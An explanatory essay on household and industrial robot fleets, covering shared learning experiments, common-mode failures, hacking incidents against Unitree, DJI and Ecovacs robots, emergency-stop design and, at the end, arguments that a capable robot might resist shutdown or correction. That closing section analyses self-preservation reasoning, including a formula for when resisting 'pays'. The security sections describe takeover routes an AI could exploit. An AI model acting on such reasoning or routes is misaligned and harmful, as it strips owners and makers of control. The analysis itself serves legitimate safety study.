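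Both AgiBot experiments partly avoid this problem because the robots send in recordings instead of weight changes. A central system collects the recordings, can train on some more than others, and returns one new set of weights. The kind of averaging Hinton describes still happens, but between the data centre processors that share the training.

Ken Goldberg, who estimated the data gap at 100,000 years, has remarked that 10,000 robots can gather as many hours of experience in one hour as one robot could in 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but an extra hour adds to what the robots learn only if it contains something new. If all 10,000 robots pick up the same mug from the same table, most of their recordings will repeat one another.

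A standard statistical formula gives a feel for how much this could matter. Suppose each robot's hour produces one noisy estimate of something the policy needs to know, such as how hard to grip a mug. Each estimate has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the robots' experiences are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

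With *N*ₑ unrelated robots the variance would be σ²/*N*ₑ. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of robots:

$$N_e = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

For 10,000 robots and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number, *N*ₑ, is about 99. Doubling the fleet to 20,000 raises *N*ₑ by less than 0.5, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. At a correlation of 0.001, *N*ₑ for 10,000 robots is about 909.

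These figures are illustrative, because neither AgiBot experiment measured ρ, and a policy learns many things at once, each with its own correlation. Ten thousand robots would probably repeat one another much more in identical warehouses than in 10,000 homes. The formula also doesn't account for rare events, where a large fleet has an advantage. If one kind of spill happens once in 5,000 hours of work, at least one of 10,000 robots will probably encounter it within an hour, while a single robot working around the clock would take about seven months on average.

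A single robot has one advantage over the fleet because it can use what it learned in its first hour during its second. Ten thousand robots that practise for one hour have time for only a few rounds of improvement, and they all make their early mistakes at once. In the 96-robot experiment, each attempt at packing a phone typically took about four minutes, including the pause before the next one, so each robot could make about 15 attempts in an hour.

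### Ninety-six robots and a phone box

Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI published their results in October 2026. Their two-armed robots practised five tasks at a table: putting flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and disconnecting a phone, screwing together a stool, and packing a phone in its box with its accessories. Packing the phone has ten steps and takes two to three minutes.

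The policies started from π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. People first taught each task by demonstration, which brought the average success rate across the five tasks to 36.3 per cent. They then watched fleets of robots at work, took over when something went wrong, and trained the policies on these corrections, which raised the average to 81.0 per cent. The robots then practised without further demonstrations or corrections, in a stage called Collective Experience Learning. This raised the average to 97.3 per cent with the largest fleet tried on each task.

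During practice, an operator marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Recordings of the successes went into a shared store, and the policy learned to imitate the movements in them. The training program used failed attempts only to search the store. It took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of a failed attempt, found the ten successful recordings with the most similar stretches, and trained the policy on those stretches more often. If one robot let the lid of the phone box topple over, the policy got extra training on moments when other robots had put the lid on properly.

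It may seem odd that a policy can get better by imitating itself, but it imitates only its successes. Write *J*(θ) for the success rate of a policy with weights θ. Yu and colleagues derive the relation

$$\nabla J(\theta) = J(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t)\;\middle|\;\text{success}\right]$$

The left side is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the success rate fastest. The expectation on the right is the direction that makes the movements *A* in successful attempts more likely, given what the robot sensed, *o*. The two directions are the same, so a small enough step towards past successes improves the policy. The proof assumes that the current policy made all the attempts, which is only roughly true when the store also holds older recordings.

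After training on demonstrations alone, the policy packed the phone correctly in 2 of 120 trials. This helps to explain why people had to correct it for a while before leaving it to practise, since a robot that never succeeds has no successes of its own to imitate.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two robots kept out of training. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, before practice and after practice with fleets of different sizes.

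| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Phone charging | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Phone packaging | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

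The rise in the success rate for phone packaging from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The gain from using 96 robots instead of 64 is less certain. The policy failed six times after practice with 64 robots and twice after practice with 96, a difference that chance could easily produce.

In every task, the policy scored lower after practice with the smallest fleet than it had before. The drop is large enough to rule out chance only in the two phone tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not collect a wide enough variety of successes to cover the situations where the policy fails.

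The results were even worse at the earlier stage, when people were correcting the robots. Corrections collected on a single robot reduced the policy's success rate on the two test robots, which were the same model, from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent for the stool and from 15.8 to 0.8 per cent for phone charging. The researchers think the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. This result bears directly on Premise 2, which is about what one robot learns.

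Pooling recordings wasn't enough by itself. The researchers repeated phone packaging with 16 robots and changed one part of the method at a time. The policy started at 79.2 per cent and reached 86.7 per cent with the full method. It fell to 64.2 per cent when it was trained on all successful recordings equally, without the search for moments resembling failures. It fell to 57.5 per cent when the program matched those moments but left out the second of movement on either side of them.

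The result also depended on how often the robots received new weights. Sending them every 500 training steps gave the 86.7 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for every 100 steps and 80.0 per cent for every 1,500. The result fell from 86.7 per cent to 70.8 per cent when the program forgot old failures faster, and to 82.5 per cent when it forgot them more slowly. So a fleet of 16 could make the shared policy better or worse, depending on settings that engineers had to find by testing.

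None of this tests Goldberg's remark directly. Within each task, every robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots collected about six times as much experience as 16 did. To test whether many robots practising briefly do as well as a few practising for longer, someone would have to compare the 96 robots with 16 that practised six times as long. The single-robot results suggest that variety between robots is valuable, which favours a fleet.

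### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Each policy in that experiment did one task, but in work from May 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a single policy to do eight. Four involved restocking and tidying shop shelves, freezers and coolers. The other four were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which usually took three to five minutes each. Three robots practised each of these longer tasks, another four practised the shop tasks, and all 16 sent their recordings to the same data store.

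The method was reinforcement learning, which can learn from failures as well as successes. The only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt. A second neural network, the critic, estimates from the recordings how likely a movement is to lead to that reward, and training shifts the policy towards movements that the critic rates highly. A companion network tracks the whole range of likely outcomes instead of a single figure, so that a rare success is not lost among many failures. This design averaged 0.91 on the long tasks, compared with 0.78 for a version that used a single figure.

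The overall average was 0.76 after demonstrations, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on stored recordings, and 0.95 after the fleet had practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total. Live practice therefore accounts for 7 of the 19 points gained.

The 95 per cent figure also combines two kinds of score. For the shop tasks, the score is the share of attempts completed, which averaged 99 per cent. For the long tasks, evaluators gave a full point for each successful step, half a point if the robot needed a second try or made a minor mistake, and nothing if it failed repeatedly. The 91 per cent for these tasks is an average over steps, so it doesn't mean that the robots completed 91 per cent of their attempts at the long tasks.

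AgiBot took part in both experiments, which tested only its own robots. No outside group has reported repeating these results or those from Physical Intelligence and Generalist.

### What people still did

Before the fleet of 16 robots began to practise, people recorded 336.6 hours of demonstrations and spent another 187.9 hours steering robots into mistakes and awkward situations so that the critic could learn from failures. These hours total almost nine times the fleet's 60 robot-hours of practice. During practice, people also intervened when they thought a robot needed correcting, and the policy learned from these interventions too.

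Yu and colleagues came closer to doing without people, since nobody corrected the robots' movements during practice. But people still had to mark every attempt and put the phone, charger and box back in place. On the day with 96 robots, the robots made 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute, and operators also monitored their safety. All the robots stopped between noon and one o'clock because the operators were at lunch.

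The software sent in the recordings, trained the policy, distributed the new weights and restarted programs that had crashed, but people still had to repair broken hardware. Although 22 of the robots had 30 faults between them that day, the fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of its working time because the other robots kept working.

Judging whether an attempt succeeded is probably the easiest of the human jobs to automate. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the estimated chance of success rose as a robot made tea properly and stayed low when it got stuck. Such an estimate might one day replace the operator's judgement. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work by Ghasemipour and colleagues, who built automatic success detectors that let a fleet of robots practise with limited supervision. Resetting the scene is harder to automate in a laboratory, where someone has to unpack the phone again. In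 a home, resetting may hardly be necessary, because the people who live there produce new dishes and laundry every day.

Even if this loop were fully automatic, people would still choose the tasks and define success. Once a policy packs every phone correctly, more practice at packing phones won't improve it. The loop doesn't invent better ways of learning, and each practice run of the 2026 system lasted only seven or eight hours. It makes a robot more reliable at a particular job, which is far from letting robots improve without limit.

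### From one body to another

Learning passes most easily between robots of the same model, but premise 2 covers all other robots too. A policy usually performs badly on an unfamiliar body without further training. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of π0.5, another Physical Intelligence model, on simulated arms that differed from the one it was trained on. It succeeded in 17.8 per cent of all attempts and in 1.9 per cent of attempts to pick something up. On a real arm called OpenYAM, three existing policies that did not support it failed or moved in a completely unsafe way every time.

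Developers can transfer skills better by training on many robot bodies from the start. Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 succeeded in 80 per cent of its attempts to fold shirts with an arm for which it had no folding data. Its training data included folding by other robots, so the skill transferred from one body to another, as premise 2 requires.

OmniAct takes the idea of training on many bodies much further. Fan and colleagues, mainly at the University of Washington, had a computer design robot arms at random, with six to eight joints and varying lengths, weights and ranges of movement. About 84 per cent of the designs collided with themselves, and 97.5 per cent of the rest couldn't get their grippers into position around ordinary objects. The researchers ended up with about a million successful attempts by 800,000 different arms, all in simulation.

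The policy receives a description of the robot's body along with the camera images. For every joint, the description gives the position, the direction of movement and the joints it connects to, all measured from the camera's point of view. The policy can therefore relate the arm to the objects in front of it and choose a different movement for a short arm than for a long one. With one small arm, it reached for a distant object from the side, but with a longer arm, it reached from above for an object at the same distance.

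In 2,000 simulated attempts with arms and rooms it had not been trained on, OmniAct succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time. A policy of an older design, trained on the same simulations but without the description of the joints, succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time. Fan and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to control the arms on some of the tasks. On those tasks, with the same limit on the number of steps, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time and OmniAct 64.7 per cent.

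OmniAct did much better when it was trained on a greater variety of robot bodies. Its success rate fell to 56.5 per cent when it was trained on half of the bodies, and to 36.2 per cent with an eighth of them. Fewer bodies also meant fewer recorded attempts, so the smaller amount of data may explain part of the drop.

In a small real-world test, OmniAct moved objects successfully in 14 of 20 attempts on a Franka, a common research arm, and in 13 of 20 on the OpenYAM, with no training on either. The policy without the joint description succeeded 11 times on the Franka and never on the OpenYAM, which was unlike most of the simulated arms. A rival policy trained specifically for the OpenYAM's type of arm succeeded 7 times. With so few attempts, 13 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent.

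All of these robots were single arms with simple grippers, and the tasks were limited to picking up, placing, opening and closing. Fan and colleagues leave two-armed robots and humanoids as an open question. Their result also involves a different kind of sharing from premise 2. One policy adapted to new bodies after long general training, but nobody showed that a chore one robot had just learned could be passed overnight to a robot of a different design.

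Companies can use each other's weights when developers publish them. AgiBot's two experiments both started from Physical Intelligence models. But adapting π0.5 to AgiBot's robots and tasks took hundreds of hours of demonstrations, whereas copying within a fleet is quick. Premise 2 is close to true for robots of one model with one operator, if enough of them contribute and engineers choose well what the policy is trained on. For the mix of robots that people would own, it is still mostly a forecast.

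### The same fault in every robot

Robots that share learned skills also share faults. Suppose a million household robots each have a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure in any given hour. If the faults were independent, about one robot would fail per hour on average. More than ten would fail in the same hour only about once in 11,000 years, so repair services and hospitals could plan for the failures.

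If the fault is instead in software that all the robots share, and the one-in-a-million chance applies to the whole fleet at once, the result is a pure case of common-mode failure. Nothing happens for about 114 years on average, and then a million robots fail in the same hour. The average is still one failure an hour, but no repair service or hospital could cope with that hour.

The correlation that makes robots' experiences repetitive has a counterpart here. If each robot fails in a given hour with probability *p*, and the failures of any two robots have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures in an hour is

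$$Np(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

The term in brackets is the same one that reduced 10,000 robots to 99. In the example, the standard deviation is about 1 failure when ρ is 0 and about 1,000 when ρ is 1. A company could lower the correlation by running several policies in its fleet, but it would have to train and test each one and would lose some of the convenience of copying.

Real fleets fall between the two extremes. During the 96-robot run, four neighbouring robots stopped within two minutes of one another because a computer ran out of memory, and they did not return to work that day. The whole fleet also depended on a single connection to a distant data centre, where servers computed its movements. Yu and colleagues' estimate of how a larger fleet would cope with faults does not include failures of those servers or that connection.

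Learning itself can produce a shared fault. If a company had sent every robot the stool policy trained on one robot's corrections, nearly the whole fleet could have suddenly lost the ability to assemble stools. That would be easy to notice, but a learned policy that made robots grip people's arms slightly too hard might spread much further before anyone realised.

As with Tesla's cars, the same channel can also deliver repairs within minutes, and a company that keeps the old weights can restore them while it looks for the cause of a fault. Retraining a million human carers would take much longer. The company can also test each update on a few hundred robots first, which can keep a fault from reaching the whole fleet.

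How much a shared correction helps depends on what triggers the fault. If the fault appears only with a certain make of kettle, a few robots will encounter it first, and the correction can reach the others before they do. In that case a uniform fleet may be safer than a mixed one, because in a mixed fleet each manufacturer has to discover its own faults. But if something triggers the fault everywhere at once, such as a particular date or a bad update sent to all the robots together, the correction will come after the damage. A hostile update would also spread as fast as a helpful one. If the fault disables the connection or the updating software, people would have to go from house to house and repair the robots by hand.

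## What an internet connection adds to the danger and to control

Premise 3 is that an internet connection extends robots' reach and lets them coordinate. It covers several kinds of connection. A server may compute the robot's movements, the maker may send it new software, the robot may send data back, a person may steer it from a distance, and nearby robots may exchange signals with it. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, describes software updates and telemetry (data a robot sends about itself) as standard for today's humanoids.

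| Connection | What the maker can do | What the owner can do | What an intruder could do | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on a server | Run a policy too large for the robot's own computer, and halt every robot at once | Buy a cheaper robot, and halt it by unplugging the router | Control every robot the server controls | The robot has no policy and must come to a safe stop |
| Software updates | Add skills, repair faults, remove functions | Accept or delay an update, if the maker allows it | Install altered software that remains after the break-in | The robot keeps its old skills and its old faults |
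| Data sent to the maker | Notice faults, collect training data | Get help without a visit from a technician | Watch and listen inside the home | The robot works on, but the maker can't see how |
| Teleoperation | Have an employee finish a difficult chore | Steer the robot while away from home | Move the robot around the home | Nobody can steer it, and a remote command to stop may not arrive |
| Links between robots | Coordinate robots in one building | Give several robots a shared job | Go from one robot to the next | The robots work separately and may get in each other's way |

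Where a robot's policy runs greatly affects how people can control it. In AgiBot's 96-robot experiment, a distant data centre computed the movements, so whoever ran the servers could have stopped all the robots at once. A robot that runs its policy on its own computer can keep working in a house with no internet.

Updates give the most lasting control because they change the robot's policy. An intruder who steers a robot remotely loses control when someone cuts the connection, but altered software stays in the machine. Makers can guard against this by signing updates with a secret key and building robots that reject any update without a valid signature. Whoever holds the key then controls what the whole fleet can do, including robots that other people have bought.

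That protection was weak in Unitree's robots in early 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's updates and the robots would accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model the company was selling. According to the entry, nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update into a robot without its owner's knowledge.

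Owners may not know what data their robots send. The security company Alias Robotics alleged that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent audio, video and location data to servers in China without notifying its operators. In a reply reported by Pandaily, Unitree said its robots work offline by default and send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, once an owner connects them. By September 2026, no independent audit of the whole robot had resolved the dispute, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*.

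### Robots that outsiders reached

On 24 May 2024, a robot vacuum belonging to Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, started shouting racist abuse. The AI Incident Database records that another chased a dog in Los Angeles the same day, and a third shouted obscenities in El Paso, Texas, five days later, until someone unplugged it. All were Deebot X2s made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, and an attacker was physically controlling them, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024).

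Swenson changed his account password, but the abuse started again. It ended only when he switched the vacuum off, PC Gamer reported. Nobody has established how many vacuums the attacker reached. Ecovacs told ABC News that it had dealt with one weakness, which researchers had made public in 2023, according to *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* in Tom's Guide.

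In the 2026 case, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI's servers accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. He could watch through their cameras, turn on their microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. He could do this from Spain, however far away the vacuums were, because they were all already connected to the same servers.

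Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. In its statement *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January, that two researchers later reported it, and that it had no evidence of anyone misusing customers' data. Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Digitec, reported that DJI's first repair fixed only part of the problem and that a second closed the access by 11 February. *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (DroneDJ, 2026) reports that Azdoufal showed journalists an email promising him $30,000. TechSpot concluded that a maker, and potentially its employees, could see into customers' homes in the same way with the right credentials.

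The most serious findings are about Unitree, partly because researchers can afford its robots and so test them more. In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the company had installed a remote-access service on its Go1 robot dogs without telling buyers. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that outsiders could see where the dogs were, watch through the cameras of any that were online and, in some cases, take control. Makris could not say whether Unitree had done this deliberately or through "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". Unitree shut the service down and said its newer models were unaffected. SecurityWeek reported that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active.

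That September the same researchers disclosed a flaw in the newer models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how it let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had already begun testing a Go2. Makris warned that an intruder could also disable a robot's software updates without the owner knowing, which would prevent the maker from using an update to repair the damage.

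Unitree was slow to respond. According to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the researchers first contacted the company in May. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. A check on 7 October found that recent updates did not address the flaw.

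AHA!, the security group that issued the notice, wrote that every robot of the four models was exposed if it ran the current software, but did not say how many robots that was. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Three researchers from the security firm Darknavy put the number of G1s alone at more than 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's figure.

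*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how Qu Shipei, one of those researchers, took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. On Qu's command, it then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist, and nobody could have used the controller to stop it.

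Later that month, at a hacker congress in Hamburg, Qu, Xu and Xiao claimed in *Skynet Starter Kit* to have found a way to take complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. According to heise's *Skynet Starter Kit*, they had also found a weakness in the G1's radio link, which Unitree said it could fix only in the next generation of hardware. No update would therefore fix existing G1s, and their owners would have to live with the flaw or replace the robot. The researchers contrasted Unitree with the American company Boston Dynamics, which had presented detailed security plans for its robot dog Spot, so walking robots don't have to be poorly secured.

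Unitree responded better in 2026 to Olivier Laflamme, an independent researcher who took complete control of a G1 and reported the flaws to the company. It fixed the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paid him $5,000, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The flaws in the robot's own software are harder to fix. Laflamme noted that an intruder could turn off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms.

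### From one robot to the next

Keeping a robot offline doesn't always protect it. OODA Loop reported that hackers at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, took control of a robot connected to the internet, which then compromised a second, offline robot by short-range radio. Fanatical Futurist (2025), a blog, adds that the second robot was compromised in under three minutes, and that the hackers then ordered a hijacked robot to attack a mannequin, which it punched to the ground.

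Makris and Finisterre called the flaw they found "wormable", meaning that one infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them without further human help. Laflamme's method could spread between G1s in the same way, but he tried it on only two robots in one room. Neither result shows how far such an infection would spread.

That depends mostly on how close together the robots are. Let *R* be the average number of new robots that each infected robot infects. If *R* is below 1, a single infection leads on average to a total of

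$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

infected robots, counting the first. At *R* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *R* = 0.9 it is 10. If *R* is above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of robots within range. A warehouse with dozens of identical humanoids could easily have an *R* above 1. Home robots are still so rare that most have no other within Bluetooth range, so *R* would be close to 0. For household robots, the bigger danger is a shared server like DJI's, which connects machines in different countries as easily as machines in the same room.

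### Who chose the goal

A person chose the goal in each of these cases. Somebody wanted to frighten Swenson's family, Azdoufal wanted to play with his vacuum cleaner, and Qu wanted to show a reporter what was possible. Even a robot that infected a nearby robot was running a program that people had written for that purpose. These were hijacks or tests of hijacks, and the machines followed the intruder's commands just as they had followed their owners'. The cases support the part of premise 3 about reach, since one intrusion can affect thousands of machines, but they don't show robots coordinating for purposes of their own.

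These cases show which routes an AI system could use if it tried to take over connected devices, because a server accepts a stolen credential from a program as readily as from a person. AI already reduces the skill a person needs to find such routes. Azdoufal, for example, used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI. Lichtenberg asks readers to imagine an AI agent in control of a whole community's home devices.

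The closest research example of this is in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), an assessment of the G1. The researchers ran an AI security agent on the robot, and it mapped the maker's cloud servers and prepared an attack on them. The researchers had installed the agent and given it the task, so this case also began with a human decision. The agent used the G1 mainly as a networked computer, and an ordinary laptop might have worked equally well.

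A vision-language-action model outputs movements, so a robot would need other software to log in to a server. The G1, for example, uses a version of ChatGPT to turn spoken commands into actions. A household robot that combines such a system with broad internet access could do far more outside the room than one whose software can only move its arms.

### Watching, repairing and stopping a fleet

A maker that can watch its robots over the internet can notice that several have begun to behave strangely before any of their owners could see a pattern. *From the stage to the shop floor* (Global Times, 2026) describes one exhibitor's wall of more than 30 screens at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. Each screen showed a live feed from a robot at work in a different Chinese city, including one in police uniform at a road junction and another in a car showroom.

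The repairs also used the network. DJI closed the flaw in the Romo without asking owners to do anything, and Unitree could repair its cloud service without touching any G1.

Cutting robots off from the internet therefore has drawbacks. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised Unitree's customers to turn off Bluetooth and use isolated Wi-Fi networks. This keeps most intruders out, but a robot without internet access can't receive the maker's software fixes or a remote command to stop.

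People may find it hard to stop a fleet of robots they depend on, even if the robots would obey the command. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, advises businesses that use humanoids to plan how they would keep working if they had to take a whole fleet offline. A hospital without such a plan might hesitate to stop its robots even when it suspects an intrusion, much as Warwick expected of countries with automatic defences.

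### The robot that engineers had to hold down

At the same conference, another robot, a humanoid, fell onto its back during a demonstration and began thrashing its arms and legs after its remote-control connection reportedly failed. Several engineers tried to restrain it and seemed unable to turn it off immediately, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026). Mala Bhargava wrote in a Mint column (2026) that they had to pin it down to switch it off.

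Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction, not to the robot acting independently. The coverage relies heavily on a video that spread online, and neither NDTV nor Pulse Nigeria names the maker. The lost connection is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. The engineers' actions are clearer because they are visible in the video.

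The robot should have become safer when it lost its signal. Báo Lâm Đồng's *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026), from a Vietnamese newspaper, points out that humanoid robots normally need a function that locks the joints or cuts the power as soon as the control signal disappears. Engineers can build this with a timer. The control station sends a short signal several times a second, and each signal restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the robot stops. With a limit of half a second, a robot moving at one metre per second travels half a metre before it begins to brake. A longer limit lets the robot keep working through brief Wi-Fi faults, but it also lets the robot travel further before braking when the signal is lost.

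How well people can stop a robot depends on what it needs the network for.

| Design | When the connection works | When the connection drops | When an intruder controls the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the network to act | The maker can stop it from anywhere | It stops | The intruder controls it until someone cuts its connection |
| Needs the network only to be stopped | The maker can stop it from anywhere | It carries on, and nobody can stop it remotely | The intruder can block the command to stop |
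| Has a physical switch independent of both the network and the policy | Anyone within reach can stop it | Anyone within reach can stop it | Anyone within reach can stop it |

The second design is the worst, because the fault that makes people want to stop the robot may also disable their means of stopping it. The robot in Beijing seems, from the outside, to have behaved this way. The vacuum in El Paso was safer in this respect, because its owner could end the hijack by unplugging it.

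Suppose a robot has a remote stop that fails once in 100 attempts and a switch that fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, they happen together once in 100,000 attempts. But if the switch only sends a message to the computer that also handles the remote command, one crash disables both, and the calculation no longer holds. Bhargava asks for a switch that cuts the power to the robot's movement without depending on Wi-Fi, the cloud or "the robot wanting to comply". Such a switch needs its own circuit between the battery and the motors.

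Somebody also has to be able to reach the switch. A switch on a humanoid's back is little use when the robot is lying on it, and a person in the bath may not be able to get to one. A handheld remote is easier to use, but people can lose hold of it. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that this happened in September 2026. The robot was supposed to be copying human movements and seems to have malfunctioned.

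Cutting the power can also cause harm. A robot vacuum just stops, but a two-legged robot may fall on whoever is next to it, and a robot lifting a patient may drop them. Such machines need a stop that first lowers the robot and its load, and cuts the power only as a last resort. Lowering them safely requires some of the robot's software to still work, so the fault that makes someone press the button could also prevent the stop from working.

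A switch also works on only one machine at a time. If 10,000 household robots misbehave in the same minute, 10,000 people have to be at home, awake and willing to approach them. A remote stop could reach nearly all of the robots within that minute, if the maker still controls the servers and the robots accept the command. Household robots need both a switch and a remote stop, along with a timer that stops them when they lose the signal.

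Premise 3 is strongest for robots that carry their policy on board, accept updates or commands without properly checking who sent them, and rely on the network to be stopped. An intruder, or an AI system with the same access, could reach many of these robots at once and then prevent their owners from stopping them remotely. The premise is much weaker for robots that install only signed updates, ignore commands from other robots, halt when they lose the signal, and have a switch that cuts power to the motors. Robots that need a server for every movement are easy to stop as long as their maker controls the server. If someone else takes over the server, they control the whole fleet, and the people in each house have to unplug the router or use the power switch.

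## Whether a capable robot would resist being corrected or switched off

A power switch works only if the robot leaves it alone and lets people reach it. Premise 5 includes the claim that some robots wouldn't. The usual argument is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running until it has reached that goal. Staying switched on then becomes an instrumental goal, one the machine pursues because it helps to reach another.

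### The coffee robot

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In his 2016 Scientific American essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he calls the Hollywood idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly" and instead imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Because the robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, it has a strong incentive to disable its own switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in its way.

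The argument has five steps.

1. The robot chooses its actions for the sake of a result, such as coffee on the table.
2. That result is less likely if someone switches the robot off first.
3. The robot's software can predict this.
4. The robot can do something that makes a switch-off less likely.
5. By the robot's own measure, doing so gains more than it costs.

Buyers will want something like step 1, since a coffee robot that makes the right movements without a cup is useless. Step 2 needs little defence. Steps 3 to 5 are much more doubtful and depend on the particular robot.

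Bostrom argued that several sub-goals help with almost any final goal, including staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. The last matters for household robots because makers correct them by installing new weights. Suppose a robot's goal is clean floors, and an update would make it vacuum less so that it doesn't wake the baby. A robot that judged the update by its present goal would count the dirtier floors as a loss, so the argument applies to correction as well as to switching off.

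Geoffrey Hinton imagined a bad actor such as Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, according to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023). He warned that the robots could eventually adopt the sub-goal "I need to get more power", and called this scenario a worst case. It begins as misuse, because a person chooses to build such robots, and ends as loss of control.

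By 2026, it no longer takes a bad actor to give robots the ability to create sub-goals, because companies advertise it. Any program that divides "make breakfast" into finding a pan and opening the fridge is doing this. The risk depends on which sub-goals it creates. A robot can stop looking for a pan once it has found one, but gaining more power would help with nearly every task and has no obvious stopping point.

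### What the argument assumes about the robot

The robot's goal has to last long enough for resistance to help achieve it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a system that has to get the coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world won't help it unless it can do so in that time. But pushing someone's hand away from a switch takes only a moment, so a short-term goal protects better against grand plans than against small acts of resistance.

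To resist being switched off, the software also needs to compare what will happen if someone presses the off button with what will happen if nobody does. A program that only reacts to its latest camera images can't do this. The software needs information connecting the button with its own power supply too, which it might lack even if it can recognise a red button in a picture.

Finally, the robot needs a way to act on what it knows. To stop people from using a switch that cuts power to its motors, it would have to damage the switch or keep them away from it. But if a button only sends a request to the robot's software, the software could ignore the request.

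Training could also make a robot resist being switched off even if nothing in its software represented the switch. Suppose a robot learns by reinforcement and gets a reward only for finished tasks, as AgiBot's fleet of 16 did. Attempts that people interrupted would earn nothing. If the robot happened to stand with its back to the wall in some attempts, where its switch was harder to reach, people might interrupt fewer of those attempts, and more of them would earn a reward. Training would then make the robot stand there more often. This possibility follows from how the method works, and developers could prevent it by leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data.

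### When resistance would pay

Even a robot that met all these assumptions might do better by letting people stop it. Carlsmith argues that whether a system chooses to seek power depends on its chance of success, how bad failure would be, and what it could get without seeking power. He applies this mainly to attempts to take over the world, but says the same reasoning covers milder behaviour such as interfering with a shutdown.

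A simplified version fits on one line. Let *S* be the value, by the robot's measure, of resisting successfully, *F* the value of resisting and failing, and *B* the value of the best alternative. If the chance of success is *p*, and *S* is greater than *F*, resistance pays only when

$$p > \frac{B-F}{S-F}$$

Suppose finishing the cleaning tonight is worth 10 to the robot, stopping now and finishing tomorrow is worth 8, and a failed attempt to resist is worth 0 because the maker would replace the robot's policy. Resisting would then be worthwhile only if the chance of success were better than 80 per cent. If the owner intended to scrap the robot, complying would also be worth 0, so any chance of success would be enough.

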